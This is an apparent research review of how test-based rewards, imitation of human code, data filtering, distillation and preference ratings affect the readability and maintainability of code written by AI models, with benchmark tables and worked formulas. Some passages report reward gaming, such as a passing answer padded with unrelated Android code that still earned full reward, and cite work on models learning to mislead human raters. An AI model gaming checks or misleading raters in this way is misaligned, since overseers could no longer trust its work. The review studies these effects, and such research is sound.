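In one case, tests revealed the drawback of a narrow fix only after later changes. A developer made an old scheduling library work with Python 3 by defining replacements for the outdated names once for the whole file. Claude Code instead corrected only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Code added later relied on the developer's definitions, and eight of ten tests failed on the agent's version because the names did not exist. A reward based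 on tests after three changes would have favoured the general fix, although the agent's version failed only because later code used those exact names.

### Extending the same program many times

The benchmark from Orlanski and colleagues runs for longer, with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints that each add requirements. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. At successive checkpoints, it must extend the tool to support two more languages, search by code structure, automatically fix what it finds, and handle three further languages. The agent sees one specification at a time, never sees the tests, and starts each checkpoint with its own earlier files but no memory of writing them.

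The researchers measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or that match patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They give each function a mass

$$\text{mass}=CC\times\sqrt{SLOC}$$

where *CC* is its cyclomatic complexity and *SLOC* its number of lines of code, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a *CC* above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten with a complexity of 2 and 16 lines. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 80 between them, so the erosion is 200/280, or 0.71.

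Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. Agent code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. The reported growth in erosion per step was about five times as fast for agents as for the human projects. However, an agent's step was a checkpoint that added a whole set of features, while a project's step was a single commit, which may be tiny, so the true difference in speed is uncertain.

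The cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last, and the share of attempts passing a checkpoint's core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The eroded code may have contributed, but later checkpoints also require harder features in larger programs. The benchmark has no run in which the same model continues from a cleaner version of the same program, so its results can't separate these causes.

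In one experiment, one prompt told the models to avoid a list of wasteful habits, and another told them to plan before coding. With either prompt, the models wrote cleaner code from the start. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But neither prompt slowed the decay in general, and code quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the first prompt ended with better code than it began with.

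These runs solved fewer checkpoints than the plain-prompt runs, though they should have solved more if cleaner code made later checkpoints easier to pass. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved when the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. The prompt listing bad habits lowered the strict solve rate by an average of 2.4 points and the planning prompt by 3.6, and both raised costs by about 12%. The differences are noisy. GPT-5.5's fall from 14.8% to 9.2% amounts to 11 checkpoints, and the plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run. The prompts may also have distracted the models from correctness. Still, a reward for strictly solved checkpoints would, if anything, have favoured the untidier runs.

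More recent models have made modest progress. As of late November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict score, 16.3%, among the 34 runs on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. The table compares several of the newest runs with GPT-5.5, the best model in the paper, and with the human projects.

| Model and reasoning effort | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
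| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
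| Human projects (average) | n/a | 0.34 | 0.19 | n/a |

GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at extra high effort is now below the human average, but the two figures may not be comparable because the site lists 341 patterns of wasteful code and the paper had 137 rules. Erosion remains well above the human level in every run in the table. Astra and Opus 5.5 both showed less erosion at higher reasoning effort, but Opus also solved slightly fewer checkpoints. Horthy reports higher strict scores on a subset of six problems, with Fable and Sol each solving 10 out of 30 checkpoints, but notes that the sample is too small to be conclusive.

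### What later tests would reward

None of these studies trained a model, so they can only suggest that a reward given after several changes would teach a model to keep earlier behaviour intact. In SWE-Maintain, an inherited failure made success on the full set of tests almost impossible, a far larger effect than the 5-point gain in the signal example. A model could learn from an effect that large much sooner than from a difference of a few points due to structure. CodeThread suggests the same, since its clearest clue in the code itself was a change in how functions handle bad inputs.

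This would make code more robust, and it would probably discourage the postage function that silently drops a parcel, once a later change depended on the error. It gives much weaker support to readability, because the structural measures did not predict which code was harder to extend, and the prompts that made code tidier did not help models pass later checkpoints.

The next reader in all three studies was also a model. Patel and colleagues didn't study people building on agent code because they would have had to recruit many developers. Some changes help both models and people. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks, splitting a huge function into named helpers let Claude find the right lines with a text search and use 35% fewer input tokens, and it would help a programmer too. But an agent can reread a long function in seconds and has no trouble keeping track of `w`, `e`, `t` and `x` in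 a 22-line program. Where models and people need different things from code, a reward from later tests would favor what helps the model.

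## What models learn about style by imitating human code

A model learns its coding style by imitating human code before training with test rewards begins, so the quality of that code affects what the model writes later.

### The loss on one variable name

In imitation training, the model works through a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that does come next. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, write the loss for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as the average of −log π(*y*|*x*). For a single answer, this splits into one term per token:

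$$-\log\pi(y\mid x)=-\sum_t \log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose a training file contains a version of the postage function with the line `for kg in weights:`, and a half-trained model gives its tokens these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss (−ln of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
| `for` | 0.60 | 0.51 |
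| `kg` | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| `in` | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| `weights` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `:` | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The loop variable's name accounts for more than 80% of the line's loss, although choosing `kg`, `w` or `x` would not change the result of any test of the function. The update raises the score of `kg` by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability. If the model had given `weight` a probability of 0.50 and `w` 0.25, their scores would fall by 0.50 and 0.25 on the same scale. A test reward would reinforce a passing program equally whichever name it used.

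Comments contribute to the loss in the same way. So does modularity, but the decision to put one parcel's pricing in its own function shows up in only a few tokens, such as the `def` that begins it. A model trained on files one at a time gets no signal about whether a function duplicates one in another file. *Seed-Coder*, a 2025 report on models from ByteDance, describes one remedy, keeping a repository's files together in part of the training data.

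### Typical code and good code

Let *q* be the share of programmers who write a particular name at a given point in code like this, and *p* the model's probability for it. Averaged over the corpus, the push on that name's score is

$$q-p$$

Imitation training stops pushing on a name only when the model uses it as often as the programmers do. If 40% of them write `w` and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, training raises that probability, even though `kg` is more informative to a reader. Unlike the style terms under a test reward, these pushes do not cancel. They pull the model toward typical code, which may be better or worse than what it wrote before.

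Estimates of typical code quality vary widely. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) used a language model to score a large public collection of code from 0 to 10, and files in most languages averaged below 5. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) ran a static analyser on 4.4 million Python functions from public repositories and found faults in only 4.98%. It cites an earlier study that found faults in 39% to 97% of the functions in three datasets, but that study's analyser mostly flagged indentation and long lines, which Improta and colleagues had already fixed with an automatic formatter. Public collections also include contest solutions, which are written to be finished quickly.

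Models that imitate typical code may also imitate its conventions. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that GitHub repositories whose commit messages showed signs of model-written commits used longer names in their code and more of the naming patterns already common in their language. The study does not establish that models caused the difference, but we would expect it if models reproduce the most common convention. In this case, the result is probably good for readers.

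The probabilities also depend on the text that comes before. After a function header with parameters `w` and `e`, a name like `x` becomes more likely, because programmers who abbreviate once tend to do it again. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5, now several generations old, had to complete code that originally contained a wrong call, and it wrote the same wrong call. Public repositories contain both the faulty version and the later fix, and the surrounding code fits either. The influence of preceding text would also explain Horthy's observation that agents copy the patterns already in a repository.

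There is little evidence that poor training code causes poor model code, except for correctness. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers and counted 101 reported links between a fault in training data and a fault in generated code. Sixty-one concern correctness, and only six concern robustness, maintainability or understandability. Only one of the reviewed papers links maintainability faults in training code to the same kind of fault in generated code, and it counted smells in model output and attributed them to the training code without testing that explanation. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) draws a similar inference from a strong correlation between smells in human and model code, but the correlation could also arise because some tasks lead to the same smells whoever writes the code. Two experiments changed the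 training data directly.

### Fine-tuning on code with and without smells

In *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025), Xue, Zhang and colleagues ran SonarQube, a static analyser, on the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a public dataset of about 450,000 functions with descriptions. SonarQube found 203,180 code smells of ten types, about two thirds of them names that broke a convention. The researchers then had a language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, rewrite the affected code one smell at a time, after which SonarQube found 17,075.

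The researchers fine-tuned three models on the original data and, separately, on the cleaned data. Each version then wrote 1,000 functions from descriptions held out of training, and the researchers used SonarQube to count the code smells. To measure correctness, they hid one line in each of 1,000 functions, had the model fill it in, and checked whether the function passed its tests.

| Model | Smells, no fine-tuning | Smells, original data | Smells, cleaned data | Gaps filled correctly, no fine-tuning | Gaps filled correctly, original data | Gaps filled correctly, cleaned data |
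|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 137 | 167 | 34 | 73.0% | 66.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 | 81.6% | 78.7% | 88.3% |

After fine-tuning on ordinary GitHub code, all three models produced more code smells than before, as expected if they had started with a tidier style than the data. Fine-tuning on cleaned code led to far fewer smells and also improved correctness. However, filling in one line is much easier than writing a function, so the gains in correctness may not carry over to whole programs.

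About two thirds of the drop in smells between the two fine-tuned versions came from fewer naming violations. SonarQube's naming rule checks only the form of a name. It flagged a function called `Eq`, which the cleaning model renamed `equality`, but it would have accepted `xyz`. The number of functions with high cognitive complexity fell from 50 to 21 across the three models, and the smallest model accounted for 24 of the 29 fewer functions.

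SonarQube both selected the code to clean and graded the results, so the models may have learned its rules more than good style in general. The cleaned data also contained a lot of code written by DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and imitating a capable model might improve correctness even if the code is no tidier. The rewriting also did some damage, since 8.7% of the rewrites in 50 projects with tests changed behaviour that the tests checked.

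Improta and colleagues avoided the problem of model-written training data by deleting code rather than rewriting it. They removed the 5.8% of their 4.4 million functions that their analyser, Semgrep, had flagged as low-quality or syntactically invalid. They fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on the full data and another on the cleaned data, then had each write the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep found quality faults in 5.85% of the functions from the model trained on the full data and 2.16% of those from the model trained on the cleaned data. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with tests, the two models solved 51% and 50%, so the cleaner data had almost no effect on correctness.

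This is good evidence that models pick up quality faults from their training code, although Semgrep covers little of quality beyond security. Of its 686 rules, 582 concern security and only 16 maintainability. The copying was also inexact, since many of the first model's faults were method calls without parentheses or `if` statements whose branches did the same thing, both rare in human code. Fine-tuning on the full data lowered the share of faulty functions from 7.09% but raised the total number of faults, so whether it made quality worse depends on which measure is used.

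Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Kadam notes that most research on improving code quality also used models from that period, and that newer models have overtaken this research.

### Filtering and rewriting the corpus

Developers can change what a model imitates by choosing its training files. Early filters applied simple rules, and later ones used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, about 2.1 for the postage line above. According to *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), developers who filter this way discard text with high perplexity. This removes noise but also favours typical code over unusual code, whatever its quality.

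Scoring code with a language model is closer to what a reviewer does. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance had a language model grade 222,066 files from 0 to 10 on readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It then trained a small model to imitate the grades, applied it to its GitHub collection and dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 10%. The Seed-Coder models also trained on about 100 billion tokens of commits, in which they had to predict which files a programmer had changed and how. A model might learn from commits how large a human fix usually is, which it cannot learn from finished files.

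Data filters differ in how they treat comments. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) describes a high-quality subset with an elevated ratio of comments to code, while *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) penalised files for overly verbose comments. A model trained on the first kind of data would probably comment more. Other recent corpora are filtered partly by popularity. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) collected only GitHub repositories with at least 10 stars, then used a model to remove poor files. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that strict filtering removed too much code and no filtering left too much noise.

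Rewriting training code changes its style without discarding files. Fujii and colleagues took Python code that had passed a syntax check and scored at least 7 out of 10 on Pylint. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite it to follow Google's style guide, with descriptive names, type declarations, modular functions and error handling, then rewrite it again to be self-contained and efficient. They continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on each version of the code. The Pylint filter raised the model's HumanEval score by just over a point, the style rewrite by 7 to 9 points, and the second rewrite by another 5 to 6.

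Gupta and colleagues did something similar in 15 languages, adding tests and documentation. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% on HumanEval when trained only on rewritten code, compared with 28.7% when trained on raw code, but on MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, it scored 5.6% compared with 58.7%. A model trained on an even mixture of raw and rewritten code scored 60.3% on MBPP but only 30.5% on HumanEval. They think that uniform style helped on HumanEval but removed the variety that MBPP needs. The steep fall on MBPP suggests trouble with the benchmark's format more than a loss of programming ability.

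These scores count passing programs, so they do not measure whether the models' own code became more readable. The loss calculation implies that it should have, since the models imitated tidier names and smaller functions. It also implies that a model trained on files with added error handling will learn to add it, which is another possible source of the needless checks and fallbacks that critics blame on test rewards.

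### Learning from another model's solutions

Much fine-tuning data now comes from other models. Tiwari and colleagues explain that, usually, a strong teacher model solves a set of problems, the developers keep the solutions that pass the tests, and a student model learns to imitate them. The tests determine only which solutions enter the data. Every token in those solutions, including names and comments, then contributes to the loss.

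The invented model described earlier wrote clean code 70% of the time, and 66% of its passing programs were clean. A student that imitated those passing programs perfectly would write clean code 66% of the time, whether it had started at 30% or at 90%. Imitation thus replaces the student's mix of styles with the teacher's, whereas a KL penalty would tend to preserve the student's own mix. A student can therefore pick up habits that its teacher acquired in reinforcement learning without undergoing reinforcement learning itself, which complicates comparisons between models trained by imitation and models trained on test rewards.

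Passing a test guarantees little about the text outside the tested code. In one case from Tiwari and colleagues, the task was to remove duplicates from a list while keeping its order. One passing answer was 114 tokens long. Another was 6,945 tokens long because it followed an equally correct function with unrelated code about Android permissions. The checker ran only the Python block, so both earned full reward, but a student model fine-tuned on the second would learn to produce the Android code as well.

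Other studies confirm that models learn more than correctness by imitation, though none measured code quality. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that student models trained on mathematics or conversation reproduced their own teacher's sentence patterns more strongly than those of other candidate teachers. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that a coding agent trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recorded work inherited the full range of its teacher's actions but varied them less. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites work by Lippmann and Yang in which small models improved more from copying a consistent style than from training on a stronger model's complex reasoning.

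Training a model only on solutions that pass tests often helps it solve tasks. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), a model that imitated 6,000 successful attempts at command-line tasks scored 33.4 on a benchmark of such tasks, compared with 28.2 for one that imitated all 10,000 attempts. But *OpenCodeReasoning*, a 2025 study of contest problems, found that models learned more from failing solutions than from an equal number of passing ones, because the failures came from harder problems.

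Developers can also apply a second criterion to the solutions that pass. Tiwari and colleagues chose the passing solution to which the teacher model had assigned the highest probability, which cut the median length of the chosen coding answers from 100 tokens to 79. This method also picked 34 answers that ran to the 8,192-token limit, compared with 14 under random choice, because endlessly repeated text is easy for a model to predict. Choosing directly for the wanted quality may work better. In the over-editing study, a model trained to imitate its own smallest passing fixes made smaller edits than one trained on test results alone.

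## Contest programming habits as a rival explanation

Public code includes many solutions to programming contests, so a model could pick up a terse, careless style by imitation alone. Contest problems also make up much of the material used in training with test rewards, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the material.

### The postage problem as a contest entry

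A contestant might solve the postage problem like this in C++. The program reads the number of parcels, a 1 or 0 for express delivery, and then the weights.

```cpp
#include <bits/stdc++.h>
using namespace std;
#define rep(i,n) for(int i=0;i<(n);i++)
int n,e;
double a[200005];
int main(){
    cin>>n>>e;
    rep(i,n)cin>>a[i];
    long long t=0;
    rep(i,n)t+=(a[i]>5?1200:a[i]>1?700:400)+300*e;
    cout<<t<<"\n";
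}
```

The first line loads the entire standard library. `rep` is a macro, a shorthand that expands into a counting loop before compilation. The array `a` is global, so any part of the program can change it, and its fixed size is just above the largest number of parcels the problem allows. All the logic is in `main`, and there are no comments. The program accepts a weight of −2 and charges 400 for it.

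These habits make sense in a contest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes the usual format, in which contestants get five to ten problems and about three hours, and a server runs each program against hidden tests. That leaves about 18 to 36 minutes per problem. The problem statement gives the range of every input and the tests stay within it, so checking for out-of-range values such as negative weights cannot help a program pass. A global array starts filled with zeros and avoids the memory limit on a function's local variables. Macros save typing but can produce wrong results. If a contestant defines `SQ(a)` as `a*a`, then `SQ(1+2)` expands to `1+2*1+2`, which is 5 instead of 9.

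Nobody has to maintain a contest program afterwards, so its author has little reason to make it clear. *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026) describes a course that gives students bonus credit for cleaning up their solutions, using clear names and adding comments, to separate "code that wins a contest" from "code that communicates".

### Where contest material enters training

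Besides general pretraining text, contest code appears in public datasets that pair problems with human solutions, such as APPS, TACO and the CodeContests set that DeepMind released with its AlphaCode system. Many newer fine-tuning sets use solutions that another model wrote, so they pass on that model's style instead of a contestant's.

Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because they come with tests. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained on the DeepCoder dataset, which has 24,000 problems with verified tests. *CWM* reports collecting 81,000 problems from contest websites. Chang and colleagues report that a single set of contest problems supplied nearly a third of the tasks in the Amazon team's coding stage. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) notes that much of the earlier work on single-answer tasks used only competitive programming. The model's developers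 added a wider range of realistic tasks in several languages, generated tests for them automatically, and saw steady gains across several coding skills.

Contest problems also train models well. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepCoder, a set of contest problems, and separately on KodCode, a synthetic dataset. The average pass rate on four benchmarks rose from 25.0% to 37.0% with DeepCoder and to 33.5% with KodCode, although the KodCode run used nearly twice as much data. Three of the four benchmarks consist mainly of contest problems, which favours DeepCoder, but the model trained on DeepCoder also did better on the basic Python problems in MBPP (76.0% against 73.2%).

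During reinforcement learning, a model usually sees no human solutions to the problems. The training cannot teach it a contest idiom that it never writes, but it can reinforce idioms the model learned earlier.

### Three possible sources of terse code

Suppose a developer trains a model with test rewards on contest problems, and the model then uses one-letter names and writes no comments. It may have learned this style by imitating contest code before reinforcement learning began. The prompt may also bring the style out, because contest statements usually call their quantities *n* and *a*, and such text tends to precede terse code. Or the reward may have favoured terse programs. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart if they look only at the finished model's answers to contest problems.

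The reward seems unlikely to favour short names directly. People abbreviate in contests because typing takes time, but a common word such as `weights` is often a single token, so a model can write it about as quickly as `w`. Contest time limits could favour faster idioms, such as quicker ways to read input, but saving a few milliseconds would rarely turn a fail into a pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the original CodeContests tests took 0.088 seconds on average in its training problems, and that 99% took less than half a second.

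Contest tasks also lack most of the pressures that could keep code clean. Many of their tests only compare printed output, so the program doesn't need any named functions. Nobody extends the program later, and there is no existing code for regression tests to protect. If a model's code gets worse after training on contest problems, the narrow tasks could therefore be the cause, and the same reward might do less harm on repository tasks.

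### Too many checks instead of too few

Imitating contest code should produce short programs with no checks or comments, but the usual complaint about recent coding agents is that they add needless checks and change more code than a fix needs.

Contest habits are a poor explanation for those extra checks. Human contest code contains few checks for a model to imitate, and contest tests use only valid inputs, so test rewards on contest problems would mostly leave a checking habit unchanged. The habit more likely comes from other training material. An explanation that attributes both terse names and excessive checks to test rewards needs a separate mechanism for each.

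Despite the mismatch, contest material could still explain some faults. Long functions are common in both contest code and agents' code. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 built up a 240-line `main()` in the benchmark from Orlanski and colleagues. But an agent could easily produce that by adding each new requirement to the same function, even if it had never seen contest code.

Terse code and wordy behaviour can also occur in the same agent. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* describes 2025 tests by the code editor Cursor, in which GPT-5 wrote overly detailed status messages but overly terse code, sometimes with single-letter variable names. Cursor turned down the model's general verbosity setting and told it to write code "for clarity first", which made the code changes much more readable. So GPT-5 could write clearer code but did not by default.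 The tests do not show whether this was due to contest code, pressure to save tokens or something else.

### Names and comments in model code

Even on contest problems, models tend not to write like contestants. In *code\_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared model-written solutions with programs people submitted to Codeforces, a contest website, before 2020. Most of the models avoided single-letter variable names and names ending in digits, and they preferred longer function names. On a set of 200 problems, 10 of 11 models wrote C and C++ code with lower cyclomatic complexity than the human code, but all 11 wrote more complex Python.

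The researchers also measured how similar the models' programs were in wording to human solutions, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. When six models saw only the problem, their Python solutions scored 0.21 to 0.27. When they also saw a passing human solution and were told to revise it, the scores rose to between 0.50 and 0.85. A revision tends to keep many of the original words, so the higher scores do not show that the models adopted a contest style on their own. The lower scores are also hard to interpret, because two people solving the same problem would use different words too, and the researchers did not compare human solutions with each other.

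*MultiAIGCD* (2025) compared human and model solutions to the same problems and found that models usually defined at least one function, while several of the human programs had none. Human programs also tended to be longer. The researchers had told the models to leave out comments, so the study provides little evidence about commenting habits. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) cites a study by Idialu and colleagues in which style was the main way to tell GPT-4's contest solutions from people's.

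Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, come closest to testing the same models on both kinds of task. They gave GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-V4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 1,735 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and 1,000 descriptions of functions from open-source projects. They scored readability with a formula that agreed with people's labels on about three quarters of 360 test snippets.

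Both people and models scored much higher on LeetCode than on the project functions, so the table gives a more useful comparison, the share of tasks on which a model beat the human solution to the same task.

| Model | Project functions | LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 64.7% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 60.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 51.3% | 55.1% |

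Compared with human solutions, three models did worse on LeetCode and two did better, so contest-like prompts did not have a uniform effect. GPT-5's drop would fit a habit of writing terse code for such problems, but needless complexity would also lower the score. The human standard also differed, because Ye and colleagues used the most upvoted solution for LeetCode, which is probably tidier than most code written under time pressure.

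The same study compared the faults in human and model code by hand, pooling both kinds of task. Where the human version was less readable, missing comments outnumbered redundant ones by 60 to 3. Where the model's version was less readable, redundant comments outnumbered missing ones by 24 to 10, and the most common fault was excessive complexity. Imitating contest code would produce the opposite pattern. For each task, the researchers used only the most readable of the five models' answers, so typical answers may have other faults.

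Other comparisons also point away from contest style. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that most of the statistical gap between human and model code lay in the choice of names, and that models' code resembled other models' code more than human code. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* found longer names alongside signs of model-written commits. Function and parameter names also contained more words, though the pattern was less consistent for variables. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* reports that inconsistent naming and redundancy were among the code smells that increased most from human to model code, although both remained relatively rare.

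These studies suggest that contest idioms do not dominate the code of finished models. They cannot show what reinforcement learning contributed, because they compare models with people rather than with earlier versions of the same models. Xu and colleagues' study of 11 models includes two that are closely matched, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Both started from the same pretrained model and differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning followed, but the paper mostly discusses the models' results as a group.

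### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

An experiment could train one copy of a model with test rewards on contest problems and another copy with the same rewards on other problems, then give both copies and the original model the same repository tasks. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the code they write.

| Source of terse style | Starting model | After contest problems | After other problems |
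|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation before reinforcement learning | Terse | Equally terse | Equally terse |
| Contest prompts alone | Not terse | Not terse | Not terse |
| Contest problems in reinforcement learning | Not terse | Terse | Not terse |
| Test reward itself | Not terse | Terse | Terse |

In the third row, training strengthens a contest style on contest problems, and shared weights carry that style over to ordinary work. Confirming the second row would also require finding that the same models write terse code when given contest prompts. The explanation could be a mixture, in which case the sizes of the changes would matter more than their direction.

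Zhu, Zhou and colleagues have trained much of this set: a starting model, a copy trained on DeepCoder and a copy trained on KodCode, all with the same algorithm and pass-or-fail reward. They measured only correctness. Other projects also have suitable checkpoints. *DRIVE* (2025) reports that results improved at each step, from a fine-tuned model through two stages of reinforcement learning on contest code. Chambon and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models before training them with test rewards. Measuring the names, comments and input checks in these models' code would take little compute compared with the training.

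Researchers should train another copy of the starting model to imitate human solutions to the same contest problems, so that they can compare imitation with test rewards. CodeContests suits this comparison because it has both tests and human submissions, though it needs cleaning. Chambon and colleagues reran the human solutions, added 430,215 correctness tests, and kept only 2,723 of the 12,275 original problems. Researchers should also match the difficulty of the problems across training sets, since *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that the average length of trained models' answers shifted with the difficulty of the training problems.

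Researchers could isolate the effect of the prompt's wording by rewriting each contest statement as an ordinary request and keeping the tests the same. The postage problem would then ask for a function that a shop's checkout can call, with no *n* or *a*. Ye and colleagues tried 16 versions of the prompt for each of 328 basic problems with Claude 4.6. The code was significantly more readable when a bare request also described the desired style or listed things to avoid. Removing the function signature, which gives the function's name and inputs, from an otherwise full prompt also made a significant difference. Contest problems that read from standard input usually lack a signature. All the prompt elements together explained less than 30% of the variation in readability, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

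The test problems should be newer than the model's pretraining data, because a model that has memorised a contest solution may reproduce its names as well as its algorithm. Ye and colleagues argue that overlap between the test problems and the training data does not undermine their comparison, since a model's code reflects what it learned from human code anyway. That is reasonable for measuring readability, but an experiment on where the style comes from has to distinguish a memorised solution from a general habit.

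## Whether human preference ratings rewarded readable code

Preference training is the stage where a person's opinion of the code can directly affect the reward. Giving tests a larger share of training therefore removed a pressure toward quality if raters were choosing readable code, but much less of one if they were mostly choosing whichever answer was correct or longer.

### From a choice to an update

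Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe how a reward model turns people's choices between two answers into numbers. It gives each answer a score *r*, so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as the reward, usually with a KL penalty.

Suppose raters compare the two postage programs, find that both work, and choose the clear one 60% of the time. The reward model fits those choices with a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The earlier formula for the optimum implies that training multiplies the odds of the clear style by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If β = 0.5, the factor is 2.25, so a model that began with 70% clear code would end with 84%. A test reward gives both programs the same score, so the share would stay at 70%.

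With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 58, and the clear share would pass 99%. Real training stops short of the optimum, but this is how a mild preference can become a near-universal habit. A mild preference for longer answers or extra comments would grow in the same way, so it matters a great deal what the raters responded to.

Preference ratings can reward readability only if the two answers being compared differ in it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of about 40,000 rated pairs from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the two answers in each pair from different models, 17 in all, which gives some variety of style. But the code answers averaged only 2,101 characters, including explanation, which leaves little room for good or bad architecture.

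### What raters were told to look for

In the early days of preference training, researchers wrote the raters' instructions themselves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a paper in which OpenAI's researchers say "we are aligning to our preferences". They also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and agreeing with them less than 75% of the time counted against a candidate rater. Raters chosen this way would reward readable code about as much as the researchers cared about it.

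NVIDIA's instructions do mention readability. Wang and colleagues required raters of the 8,857 code pairs to have software engineering work experience. Besides applying the general guidelines, these raters had to assess whether the code had enough comments to be readable and followed established coding styles. They rated each answer on five axes, starting with correctness and completeness, then gave one overall preference, from "slightly better" to "much better", with a written reason of 10 to 50 words.

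Readability could affect a rater's choice, but only as one consideration among several. The reward model learns from the overall preference, which doesn't record whether a rater chose an answer for its comments or because the other one had a bug. The two points in the instructions are also the easiest to check. A rater can see missing comments without understanding the program, but has to read two functions to notice that they should share a helper.

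Three to five people rated each pair of answers, and their agreement was 0.897 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure overstates how much programmers agree about code, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings closest to one another and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. It also measures agreement on the overall choice, which could be high because one answer clearly worked and the other did not.

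*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the previous dataset in the series, gives some evidence about raters' reasons, although it left out code prompts. A language model classified the raters' written justifications. Factors close to the dataset's own attributes, which include helpfulness, correctness and clarity, appeared in 90.1% of them, and stylistic factors in 5.9%. The paper attributes this to its instruction to focus on substance. But people may not know, or may not report, what swayed them, and the paper acknowledges that earlier studies found that style substantially influenced human judgements.

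### Reading the code or running it

Raters who can run a program may judge it mainly by its behaviour, which is also what tests check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave programming students ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. In a pilot, the students relied on their own simple tests, about 2.4 per program.

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a public website they built that runs two models' programs and shows the results side by side before people vote. They argue that people often misjudge code they cannot run. In their example, two models wrote code for a web gallery. It was hard to tell from the source which was better, but one was clearly superior once both pages were running. Voters could also rate maintainability, but that was optional.

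From more than 14,000 conversations, Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes in which the code had run. They asked 15 language models to predict whether each vote went to the first answer, the second or a tie, once from the conversation and code alone and again with the output as well. Thirteen of the 15 predicted more accurately with the output, and GPT-4o rose from 54.6% correct to 63.8%. Many votes evidently depended on what appeared on the screen, where a web page looks the same whether its code is tidy or tangled. Even the best model missed about a third of the votes, which may reflect readability, noise or both.

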